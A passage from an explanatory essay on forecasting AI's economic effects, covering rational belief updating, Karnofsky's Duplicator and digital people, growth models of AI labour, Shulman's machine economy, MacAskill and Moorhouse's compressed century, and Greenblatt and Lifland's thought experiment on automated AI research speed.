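She can also expect a certain amount of surprise without knowing whether it will raise or lower her probability overall. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is a person's current probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. They showed that for a consistent reasoner the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. At 10%, her uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she learns the answer all at once, there is a 10% chance that her probability rises by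 0.9 and a 90% chance that it falls by 0.1, so the expected squared change is 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09. If she learns it in stages, the expected total is the same.

People don't quite manage this. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over 3,000 forecasters who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

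Both results complicate Carlsmith's advice. One impressive report from a machine is probably weak evidence about who will work at an insurance company in 2046. If the woman expects such a report to move her estimate to 30%, she may be predicting an overreaction. In that case, she should give the 30% less weight and keep her estimate closer to where it was.

### When to distrust a later self

If by "this would move me to 30%" she means that good machine reports would justify 30%, her numbers conflict and she has to change one. They may not conflict if she is only predicting her mood.

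She needs a further principle to get from the prediction to a conflict. Under this principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called Reflection, a person who supposes that she will later hold some probability should, on that supposition, hold it now. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find this implausible as a general requirement. Briggs (2009) collects the counterexamples in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from David Christensen, a person is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure she can fly by flapping her arms. She obviously should not believe this in advance.

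In another case, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at the imaginary William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that after a few years among them she would believe in God. Her enrolment is no evidence that God exists, so she shouldn't move towards belief now. Briggs concludes that Reflection applies strictly only to someone who is certain that she will update properly on true evidence, and approximately to someone who is close to certain.

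Much of the foreseeable change in beliefs about AI could be of the William James kind. If the woman took a job among people who talk every lunchtime about the end of office work, her estimate might well rise to 30% within a year, and she could predict this before she started. If she joined a firm where everyone found the subject embarrassing, her estimate might well fall, and she could predict that too.

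Other people's opinions can still be evidence. If specialists who have studied the question separately come to agree, she has learned something, and Carlsmith counts experts signing letters and quitting their jobs among the legitimate reasons for changing one's mind. It would help her to ask whether she would change her mind in the same way if she read her colleagues' reasons at home and never had to spend time with them.

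Carlsmith accepts that a later self can be the worse judge. A man with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely to him once he is on the plane, and he shouldn't adopt that estimate before boarding. On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then. He applies this in both directions, so if he meets advanced machines and finds them less frightening than he expected, he will take it as a sign that he had been too afraid. That seems right as a default, but it is a judgement about his own character, and someone who knows she is easily swayed should trust her future self less.

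### The cost of feeling what one believes

Carlsmith warned in passing that making a frightening belief vivid isn't always good for people. Nathan Barnard, who had already experienced this, replied to the essay with *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. About six months earlier, he had begun to feel at a gut level what he already believed about AI and his own death. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off exams and thought less clearly. He also examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and thought his views on AI safety had improved somewhat, but he judged that these benefits weren't worth the harm.

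This is one person's experience, and Barnard gave reasons it might not generalise. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain.

Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings in practice is a separate question from what they show about the truth. Barnard's case suggests that the two questions are harder to separate than this implies, because he thought that feeling his beliefs emotionally had, on balance, made him worse at forming true ones.

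He also pointed out that people are bad at predicting their own emotions. He gave the example of Charles de Gaulle, who recalled finding that he had no fear of death after he was shot in the First World War. This is a problem for advice that begins with asking how one will feel. The woman may do better to ask what probability she would write down after seeing the machine's reports, and why. She can use that answer to correct her 10% without having to feel differently about 2046.

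## A world in which people can be copied

Good writers of insurance reports are hard to find and take years to train. But if somebody built a machine that could write the reports as well as the woman with the better assistant does, her firm could order a hundred copies of it.

A world with machines as capable as people is easier to think about by imagining copies of people instead, because people have less reason to argue about what machines can do. In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked what would happen if people could copy themselves.

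### The Duplicator

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the device from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which a boy walks into a machine and two identical boys walk out. In his version, anyone can use the device, and it works quickly. A copy starts with the original's memories and skills, as they are now or were on some earlier date, and behaves like a normal person. People can make as many copies as they like, but each one has a noticeable cost.

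Ordinary cloning would have a much smaller effect, because it produces a baby with the same genes, who needs a couple of decades of food and schooling before she can do an adult's job.

The most obvious effect would be on people who are hard to replace. Karnofsky points out that such people are usually overbooked, and that many others work full time to protect their schedules. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and a few could retrain as physicists. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company and make decisions as he would.

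He also imagines copies of the US president meeting any voter who asks. That example is weaker, because the voter presumably wants to meet the person who holds the office, and only one copy can hold it. The device can't multiply authority or fame in the way it multiplies skill.

The Duplicator is useful mainly because it isolates one change. A firm that wants more lorries can pay someone to build them, but no amount of spending will produce many more experienced engineers by next year. With the Duplicator, people can produce labour the way they produce lorries, while everything else about the world, including the amount of office equipment, stays the same.

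### Ideas, output and people

Karnofsky's larger claim is about economic growth. Output depends on how many people work, how much capital they have (machines, buildings, sources of energy) and how productive they are. People's ideas make everyone more productive. For most of history, more output let people raise more children, who had more ideas, so growth could lead to more growth.

That loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), dates the break to about 1880. Since around 1900, output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year without speeding up. Economists dispute how well the loop explains the earlier millennia, as Karnofsky accepts. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because people could use extra output to copy more people, who could start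 work the same week.

In a small example from Karnofsky, a hundred people produce 100 units a year. They can make one more copy for every 10 units of output, and their ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas, this economy develops as follows, compared with one that starts out the same but can't make copies.

| Year | Output with copying | Output with 100 people throughout |
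|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 189 | 122 |
| 10 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | 6,429 | 198 |

For a few years the difference isn't dramatic. By year 15 the economy with copying is more than thirty times as large as the one without it, and soon afterwards the numbers become implausibly large.

The example assumes that each person's ideas go on raising productivity by the same percentage for ever. Karnofsky notes that ideas may get harder to find, in which case a growing number of researchers could be running to stand still. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard model that allows for this. Slightly simplified, it has two equations:

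growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Y = A × K^β

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much they raise output. R is research effort, and k is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers produces less than twice the progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. If φ is above 0, progress gets harder as ideas accumulate. Y is output, and K is everything else that people can pay to have more of, including copied workers. β measures how much output rises with K when there are no new ideas.

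In the long run, a 1% increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas by λ/φ per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for this ratio from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 25%.

This keeps growth slow where births limit the population. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, productivity grows by about 0.3% a year, and if the number stops growing, progress peters out. Davidson therefore treats stagnation, as well as explosive growth, as a serious possibility for this century.

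If output limits the population instead, doubling output lets the economy support twice as many workers, machines and researchers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, and the extra research adds another 25%, so output rises by a factor of 2.5. The higher output can support a larger round of copies, so growth accelerates. This happens whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. With λ/φ estimated at 0.32, β must be above 0.68.

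The usual argument for setting β at 1 is that people could build a second factory just like the first and staff it the same way. Limited land and minerals would pull β below 1, but it could fall a fair amount before the acceleration disappears. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that nobody has tested such models anywhere near the conditions they describe.

### What a copy costs

Much of this remains true even if nobody has any new ideas. Suppose that each worker, original or copy, produces 100 a year, and that the owners reinvest 50 of it in more copies. If a copy with all its equipment costs 50, each worker pays for one new worker a year and the workforce doubles annually. If it costs 500, it takes ten workers to pay for each new one, so the workforce grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years.

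Wear and tear makes the difference larger. If a tenth of the workforce breaks down or retires every year, the number of cheap copies still grows by 90% a year. At a cost of 500, new copies only replace the workers lost, and growth stops.

So the conclusion depends on the cost of everything a copy needs, which is easy to underestimate with software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but to do a second job, the copy needs its own computing power, electricity, a building to house the computers and a share of the factory that makes them.

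Some of these costs are falling quickly. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year over five years. If the whole cost of a copy fell to a third of its level each year, it would drop from 500 to about 56 in two years, and annual growth would rise from 10% to 90%. But if 400 of the 500 goes on buildings, power and robots that don't get cheaper, the cost can't fall below 400 and growth can't exceed 12.5%.

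Erdil and Besiroglu put dollars on the threshold. They call growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% a year. In a version of their model without technological progress, in which investment goes partly into AI workers and partly into ordinary capital, this happens if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of an average American worker and s is the share of output that people save. They estimate c by dividing a rough figure for the brain's computation by what hardware delivers per dollar, which gives $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, and Western countries have saved at such rates. At $50,000 the economy would have to save about 46%, which few countries have ever managed.

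The $15,000 figure is the least certain part of this calculation, because estimates of how much computation the brain does vary by many orders of magnitude and the figure assumes software as efficient as a brain. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents already costs far more than $15,000 a year at list prices, and none of those agents could replace an average worker.

### Digital people, and machines that aren't people

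In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky moves the argument from the Duplicator, which nobody expects anyone to build, to digital people, which he thinks will probably be possible one day. A digital person is a computer simulation of a particular person, perhaps made from a detailed scan of her brain, that lives in a virtual environment and reacts as she would. He assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most jobs.

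Digital people would have some advantages over Calvin's copies. A digital person might run thousands of times faster than a human, or more slowly to save money. She could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, keep the one that succeeded, and let the rest retire to a pleasant virtual life run at a slow, cheap speed. She could also have a copy meditate for several years to find out whether meditation suits her, which would be a better-controlled experiment than psychologists can run today.

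Much of Karnofsky's post is about the dangers. Whoever controls the server controls everything that the people on it experience, and could force them to work, or could add software that resets their society whenever anyone tries to remove the ruler.

Rights would also affect the growth argument, though his post doesn't pursue this. In the example above, the owners reinvest half of what each worker produces. A digital person with human rights would presumably keep her wages, and she might rather spend them on a bigger virtual house than on more copies. If she reinvests 5 a year instead of 50, the number of copies grows by only 10% a year, even if each copy costs just 50. The fastest growth needs workers who are very thrifty or who don't own what they produce.

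Digital people also lack hands. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, from Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, answers that they would only need more computers for their numbers to grow. They could do the design work virtually, while robots mined the metal, ran the factories and made the solar panels. This seems right, but the cost of a copy then has to include the cost of the robots.

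In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky makes a similar argument without copied people. He describes AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology, and calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA needn't match people at anything else. If it can find ideas, including ideas for making more PASTA, then more PASTA leads to more ideas and more ideas lead to more PASTA, the same feedback loop that copied people would create. He explains that the computers of 2021 hadn't created this loop because people still had to do part of the work, and the supply of people grows slowly.

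The argument about digital people doesn't fully carry over to AI, because an AI system may lack some of a person's abilities. A copy of Doudna can do everything Doudna can, including things nobody has thought to list. But an AI system that does 95% of her job leaves the rest to somebody else, and that remainder may limit how much gets done overall.

### An economy run by machines

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has probably followed the premise further than anyone else. In a long interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he assumes AI that can do any human job on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, and robots at least as good as human bodies.

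His central point is the one the Duplicator isolates. In most growth models, people can accumulate capital but not labour, so extra factories become less and less useful without people to staff them. If machines can staff them, the economy's growth rate depends on how long the whole system of chips, robots, mines and power stations takes to build a copy of itself.

He thinks a leading AI chip, which cost about $30,000 at the time, has raw computing power close to a brain's. Skilled work at $100 an hour would pay for the chip in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of nonstop work. But expanding production quickly would raise the price. TSMC, the main manufacturer of such chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover their full value in one year, it would have to raise its prices to about two and a half times their current level. If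 the price of the chip rose in proportion, the chip would take about a month to pay for itself.

Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks that with good enough software, a robot could replace several workers and pay for itself in under a year. Solar panels in the best locations return the energy used to make them in about two thirds of a year, and he expects better technology to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. He cites duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days, and cyanobacteria, which can double in 12 hours, as evidence that physics allows such speeds.

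Shulman then estimates how large such an economy could get. People use about 10^13 watts, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that sunlight would give each person about a million watts, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman values 50,000 professionals working around the clock at more than $50 billion per person per year, although $100 an hour gives about $44 billion. As he says, the price of a lawyer's time would collapse, so nobody would be that rich in any ordinary sense.

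The chip calculation has the same weakness. The chip pays for itself in two weeks only for the first few copies, which earn today's wages. By the ten-millionth copy, the price of skilled thinking will have fallen unless factories, energy and everything else used alongside it have grown too. The large input that grows most slowly therefore matters much more than the chip.

Shulman's own evidence supports a doubling time longer than a month. He notes that some makers of complex products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years, which means doubling about every two years. At that rate the machine economy would still meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. The monthly figure depends on technology that nobody has built, and duckweed is a weak guide to it because duckweed can multiply without making semiconductors. When the interviewer objected that complicated organisms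 generally multiply more slowly, Shulman answered that they spend much of their time finding food and, in the human case, learning. Machines could have ample energy and copy a trained mind whole. That would remove two causes of delay, but a chip factory has many others.

### What might hold the copies back

Land and energy will eventually stop the growth. By Shulman's figures, energy use could rise about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before waste heat made the planet too hot. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a decade, and one that grew by 10% a year would take over seventy years. We can therefore infer little from the limit about how fast the first few doublings could be. In the first year, a shortage of grid connections near a data centre could matter much more than waste heat.

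The need for equipment is harder to dismiss, because chip factories take years to build. Shulman thinks this is partly because manufacturers fear building plants that nobody will need, and partly because trained staff are scarce. Certain demand and an unlimited supply of expert engineers would remove both causes. Until there are enough robots, people could do the physical work that the machines plan.

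Some processes take time however many people work on them. Nobody can learn in a week how a treatment given in infancy affects people at eighty. Shulman accepts that such steps could cap growth, but says he has looked for one that would and hasn't found a good candidate, because researchers can run many experiments in parallel, simulate some and work around others. But he was looking for a step that rules out rapid growth altogether. A few dozen ordinary delays of several months each would be enough to lengthen the doubling time from one month to a year or two.

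Economists most often object that growth will be limited by the tasks machines can't do. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on everything else, and sectors where productivity grows slowly come to dominate the economy. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which growth stays limited even though machines take over nearly all tasks.

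Shulman replies that many supposed exceptions, such as management or marketing, are jobs that people do, so the premise that machines can do every human job already covers them. He also points out that agriculture shrank from most of the economy to a small part of it while people became far richer. If a sector that resists automation grows from 1% of the economy to 99% because everything else has become so abundant, the economy has already grown enormously.

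How well the second reply works depends on whether people can substitute one thing for another. Suppose a report used to take ten hours of work at the woman's firm, and now a person must only spend ten minutes signing it. If people work no more hours than before, the firm can produce at most sixty times as many reports, however many machines it buys. That is an enormous increase, but it is fewer than six doublings. If each report needed an hour of human attention, the firm could produce at most ten times as many.

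She might also doubt that anyone would want sixty times as many insurance reports. Demand for any one product runs out, and Shulman expects spending to move to things like housing and medicine. He thinks the strongest case for human work is in services where people want a person. Someone once claimed that there would never be robot nannies, but Shulman thinks parents would doubt this if they could have a patient, witty and medically trained one at any hour for almost nothing. If incomes are roughly equal, a parent who insists on a human nanny has to work about an hour for each hour of care. Incomes may not be equal, though, since a few people might own most of the machines and hire everyone else cheaply. In either case, a preference for human service wouldn't slow the factories that make chips and robots.

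Governments could slow this growth. Rich countries already restrict the building of homes and power plants, at great cost to themselves. Shulman thinks that some country would loosen its restrictions, as Dubai did to attract business, and that its rivals would follow once they saw its income and its army. If a country's industry doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth but would probably need lasting worldwide coordination.

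This argument is weaker because so few companies make the equipment. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the machines that print the most advanced chips. While that remains true, a handful of governments could restrict the supply of copies without worldwide agreement. An ambitious emirate can waive its planning laws, but it would still need a supply of chips.

### Research or ordinary work

Karnofsky's PASTA drives growth through research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the larger effect would come from machines doing ordinary jobs.

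The article starts from American data for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research accounted for roughly 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for about as much, which together make up about a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American firms spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so a machine that can do both has far more ordinary work than research to take over.

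By the article's figures, a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research. But we can't simply extrapolate from this to a millionfold increase in researchers. The figures may also understate the contribution of research, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Epoch AI acknowledges this and checks its case against Bloom's estimates, which credit research with all productivity growth. Even on those estimates, an increase in research raises output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

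This weakens the case for PASTA more than the case for the Duplicator. In the example with copies at 50 or 500, the workforce grew without any research. Epoch AI itself expects broad automation to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. It disagrees with Karnofsky mainly about where the extra output would come from and what people would see first.

On this account, people would see disruption in ordinary jobs. Researchers do much more than reason, so machines that could replace them entirely could replace most other workers too. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. These judgments are guesses by Epoch AI's staff, who used an AI model to classify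 the tasks of other research jobs, so the exact proportions aren't very reliable.

If Epoch AI is right, the woman should expect machines to take over the work in her office before the work in the laboratory. Agents at OpenAI already finish short research tasks unaided, which is some evidence against that order. But AI researchers do most of their work on computers, while a medical scientist still has to prepare tissue samples.

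## A world in which research runs faster

Two thought experiments from 2025 change the speed of research, whereas the Duplicator changes the number of people doing the work. In one, a hundred years of inventions arrive within ten years. In the other, three AI companies have the same computing power but very different amounts of time to think.

### The century from 1925, in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list what people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025, then imagine all of it happening in the decade after 1925. The list includes the structure of DNA, penicillin, the atomic bomb, fascism, decolonisation and the internet. Each event comes ten times sooner after 1925 than it really did, so the moon landing of 1969 moves to mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the United Nations, the World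 Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months.

The effect on decisions is easiest to see with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. By the same rule, the Soviet Union tests its own bomb five months after Hiroshima rather than four years. The Cuban Missile Crisis starts in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believes war has broken out, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

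MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if everything ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts, history would be the same except for the dates. But they think the danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up, such as human learning and the timing of elections. So they offer another version, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would then include less than 22 waking hours.

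The 31-hour crisis is the least convincing part of the exercise. The real one took thirteen days partly because ships were sailing to Cuba and the leaders wanted time to think, and faster invention wouldn't obviously shorten either. It would shorten the gaps between inventions, when governments do much of their preparing. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. If diplomats had kept their usual pace while weapons scientists worked ten times as fast, the Soviet Union would already have had a bomb for five months, and much less reason to listen. (The real plan failed anyway.)

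The woman with the better assistant could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the insurance regulator takes two years to write rules for machine-written reports, which isn't slow for a regulator. By the time it publishes them, the machines will have improved as much as they once would have in twenty years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress is harder to manage than slow progress, though they don't claim it is worse. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a lot, but people would still have to read and weigh the advice, and politicians would still serve terms that last years.

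### Whether such a decade is likely

The compressed century is a conditional claim and gives no reason to expect such a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately, from growth rates, that one is coming.

They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and estimate that on current trends it grows at least 25-fold a year. This figure comes from multiplying two trends. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and a model of a given ability needs about a tenth as much to run. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times 4%, which fits their statement that AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. Measured in doublings per year, AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast.

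While AI does little of the world's research, growth in AI research barely affects the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that within two decades AI will contribute as much research as all human researchers together. At that point, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

To estimate the effect on technology, they use a growth model of the same family as the one for copied workers. In that model, a century of progress in ten years needs research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, which means not quite doubling every year. (That this number is also 600 is a coincidence.)

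"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a conservative scenario in which companies can't scale up training any further and AI doesn't set off self-sustaining improvement in its own software. Research effort still rises fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises its estimate of the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. The scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow down.

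One published objection is that the 25-fold figure for AI and the 4% figure for humans measure different things. The AI figure counts every improvement in chips and software as extra researchers, while the human figure leaves out the better computers and tools that people also get every year.

This complaint is fair, but the argument depends little on the ratio of 600, since it only needs total effort to grow fast enough after parity. Crediting people for their tools has more effect on how much effort is required to repeat the last century's progress in ten years. If human effort, with tools included, had been growing by 8% a year rather than 4%, it would have risen 2,200-fold over the century rather than 50-fold. That progress would then have taken far more effort than the 4% figure implies, and so would repeating it. In a simple version of the model, the requirement rises from hundreds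 to tens of thousands, before any allowance for experiments. The conservative scenario would still meet it, but with much less to spare.

The scenario itself is easier to doubt. Its trends depend on one another, because investors have less reason to buy chips if software stops improving. It also has research effort growing fivefold every year for ten years after companies have run out of electricity for larger training runs. That is conservative only compared with the other scenario, in which effort grows 25-fold a year.

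Laboratory experiments could still slow research down, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, much as Shulman does, that researchers could simulate some of them and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. Because overall progress is an average, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none.

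That last reply undermines their own illustration, because penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb all needed factories and physical tests. A decade with two centuries of progress in mathematics and hardly any in medicine might average out to a century of progress. But it would look very little like 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed, and it might produce no new weapon that could cause a crisis.

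### Three companies with the same computing power

The dispute about laboratories is over how much faster research goes when only the thinking speeds up. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) addresses this question for AI research, where experiments need computer chips more than lab equipment. It describes three companies trying to improve AI algorithms.

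| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's staff after rapid hiring | Like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

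An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, and it is the same for all three companies. SlowCorp's 500 million chips, running for one week, provide 9.6 million chip-years. But SlowCorp gets only about 15 researcher-years from its staff, while NormalCorp gets 4,000 and AutomatedCorp gets 10 million.

AutomatedCorp represents a company that has 10 million chips for one calendar year. Its 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person, partly because they never stop. To them, the year seems to last fifty years and the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their actual speed, so the table lists a fiftieth as many chips.

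Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. That would make NormalCorp's progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp's. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by about as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and staff by far more, so he expects at least as large a speed-up, with a best guess of twentyfold.

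The argument is that if much less researcher time would cripple a company, much more should help it a great deal. Anyone who accepts only the first claim has to explain what is special about the amount companies have now. Conversely, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

To make the present seem less special, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have about as much computing power as people but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as the median human one. An ordinary alien company is much like SlowCorp, and NormalCorp is what the aliens imagine automated research would look like. If they dismissed that idea because they thought chips were the real limit, Greenblatt estimates that they would be badly wrong. He sees no good reason to be confident that people are in a different position.

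### Where the symmetry might fail

Suppose an advance takes NormalCorp twelve months, six of thinking and six of waiting for experiments to finish. If its staff thought twenty times more slowly, the advance would take 120 + 6 = 126 months, ten and a half times as long. If they thought twenty times as fast, it would take 0.3 + 6 = 6.3 months, so progress would be slightly less than twice as fast. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only modestly better than NormalCorp.

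On these figures, the slow aliens would spend 120 of their 126 months thinking, so they would be right to expect a great deal from faster researchers, but people would be wrong to expect as much. The comparison with the aliens is persuasive only while nobody knows how a company's time divides between thinking and waiting, which a company could measure.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this problem. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow very little wheat, but a farmer with a hundred times the usual water won't grow much more than usual. If AI companies have already balanced what they spend on staff and on chips, extra thinking might add little, like the extra water. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and research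 kept working throughout. They add that companies can't simply buy faster researchers or much better ones, so the present balance may not be the best one.

A commenter on the post called this a straw man. In the commenter's version of the bottleneck view, the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. As chips became plentiful, companies ran bigger experiments, so this number did not grow ten-million-fold.

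Greenblatt said he didn't understand the view well enough to address it properly, but offered some low-confidence replies. He suggested that if large experiments are scarce, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set it back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At twenty times today's speed, it could make up that loss in about ten weeks, although the twentyfold speedup was what the two of them were arguing about.

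The commenter agreed that aiming smaller was plausible, but doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's barely coherent 2019 model, because such a model is too weak for the techniques to have any visible effect. Greenblatt answered that if small experiments taught nothing about large models, all past progress on algorithms would be irrelevant to powerful AI, yet companies still use designs first tested on much smaller systems. Both points can be true of different techniques, in which case AutomatedCorp would be very fast at some kinds of research and stuck on others.

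Another commenter imagined a different slow company, with 200,000 chips for fifty years and staff who work four hours a year, for a total of 200. The staff have roughly as much time to think as SlowCorp's, and the company has the same number of chip-years, but the commenter expected it to get a lot more done. Part of the reason is that ten times as many chips generally can't finish a training run in a tenth of the time, because the chips have to exchange data.

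Greenblatt replied that the post had already told readers to ignore this. They could imagine that SlowCorp's chips were magically fifty times as fast. The commenter answered that SlowCorp would then also need magical networking, magical shipping and fifty times as much data from the outside world, and that these intuitions were impossible to switch off. (Greenblatt thought that such things hardly matter over a single year.)

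This objection seriously weakens the argument. If the redesigned company does better with the same thinking time, some of SlowCorp's imagined handicap comes from slow experiments. Greenblatt's tenfold guess then overstates the effect of having less researcher time, and by the symmetry argument, the effect of having more is overstated for AutomatedCorp too.

A commenter also objected that SlowCorp is a fair mirror image of AutomatedCorp only if it has adapted its methods to its resources, because AutomatedCorp has plenty of time to adapt its own. With today's methods, SlowCorp would probably flounder, because it has 625,000 chips for every researcher and today's large training runs take longer than a week. But if researchers had always been so scarce, the field would have developed differently. Training runs might finish in a day, and software would do much of the tuning that people now do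 by hand. The commenter had no idea how quickly this adapted company would progress.

Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one, to make up for the time people need to get started. But the extra week wouldn't change methods that the whole field had built up over a decade.

They had already allowed for the difficulty of coordinating large teams. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many, so the argument doesn't assume that the ten-thousandth researcher is as useful as the thousandth. A commenter worried that a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even under about the harshest penalty for adding workers he had seen in the economics literature, having fifty times as many would help as much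 as making the original workers five times faster, and AutomatedCorp's researchers also work faster.

If AutomatedCorp sped up work on algorithms more than twentyfold, Greenblatt would expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year of its appearance. But the speedup in the twelve-month example is less than twofold, and the thought experiment doesn't rule out one that small.

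Only measurements could narrow this range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. An earlier attempt to estimate how far labour can replace chips, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

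### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AutomatedCorp starts with its researchers already built. In practice, companies would reach that point gradually, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. This has begun to some extent, but it is much less clear whether the help compounds.

Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of this process from their workshop. Some expected an explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research and raises its pace by 20%, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. Others expected a fizzle, in which AI takes over just as much of the work but each round of improvement is too small to drive the next. In a third picture, AI speeds up some tasks, but the others limit how fast research can go. In the fourth, people keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so research may go very fast with people still at its centre.

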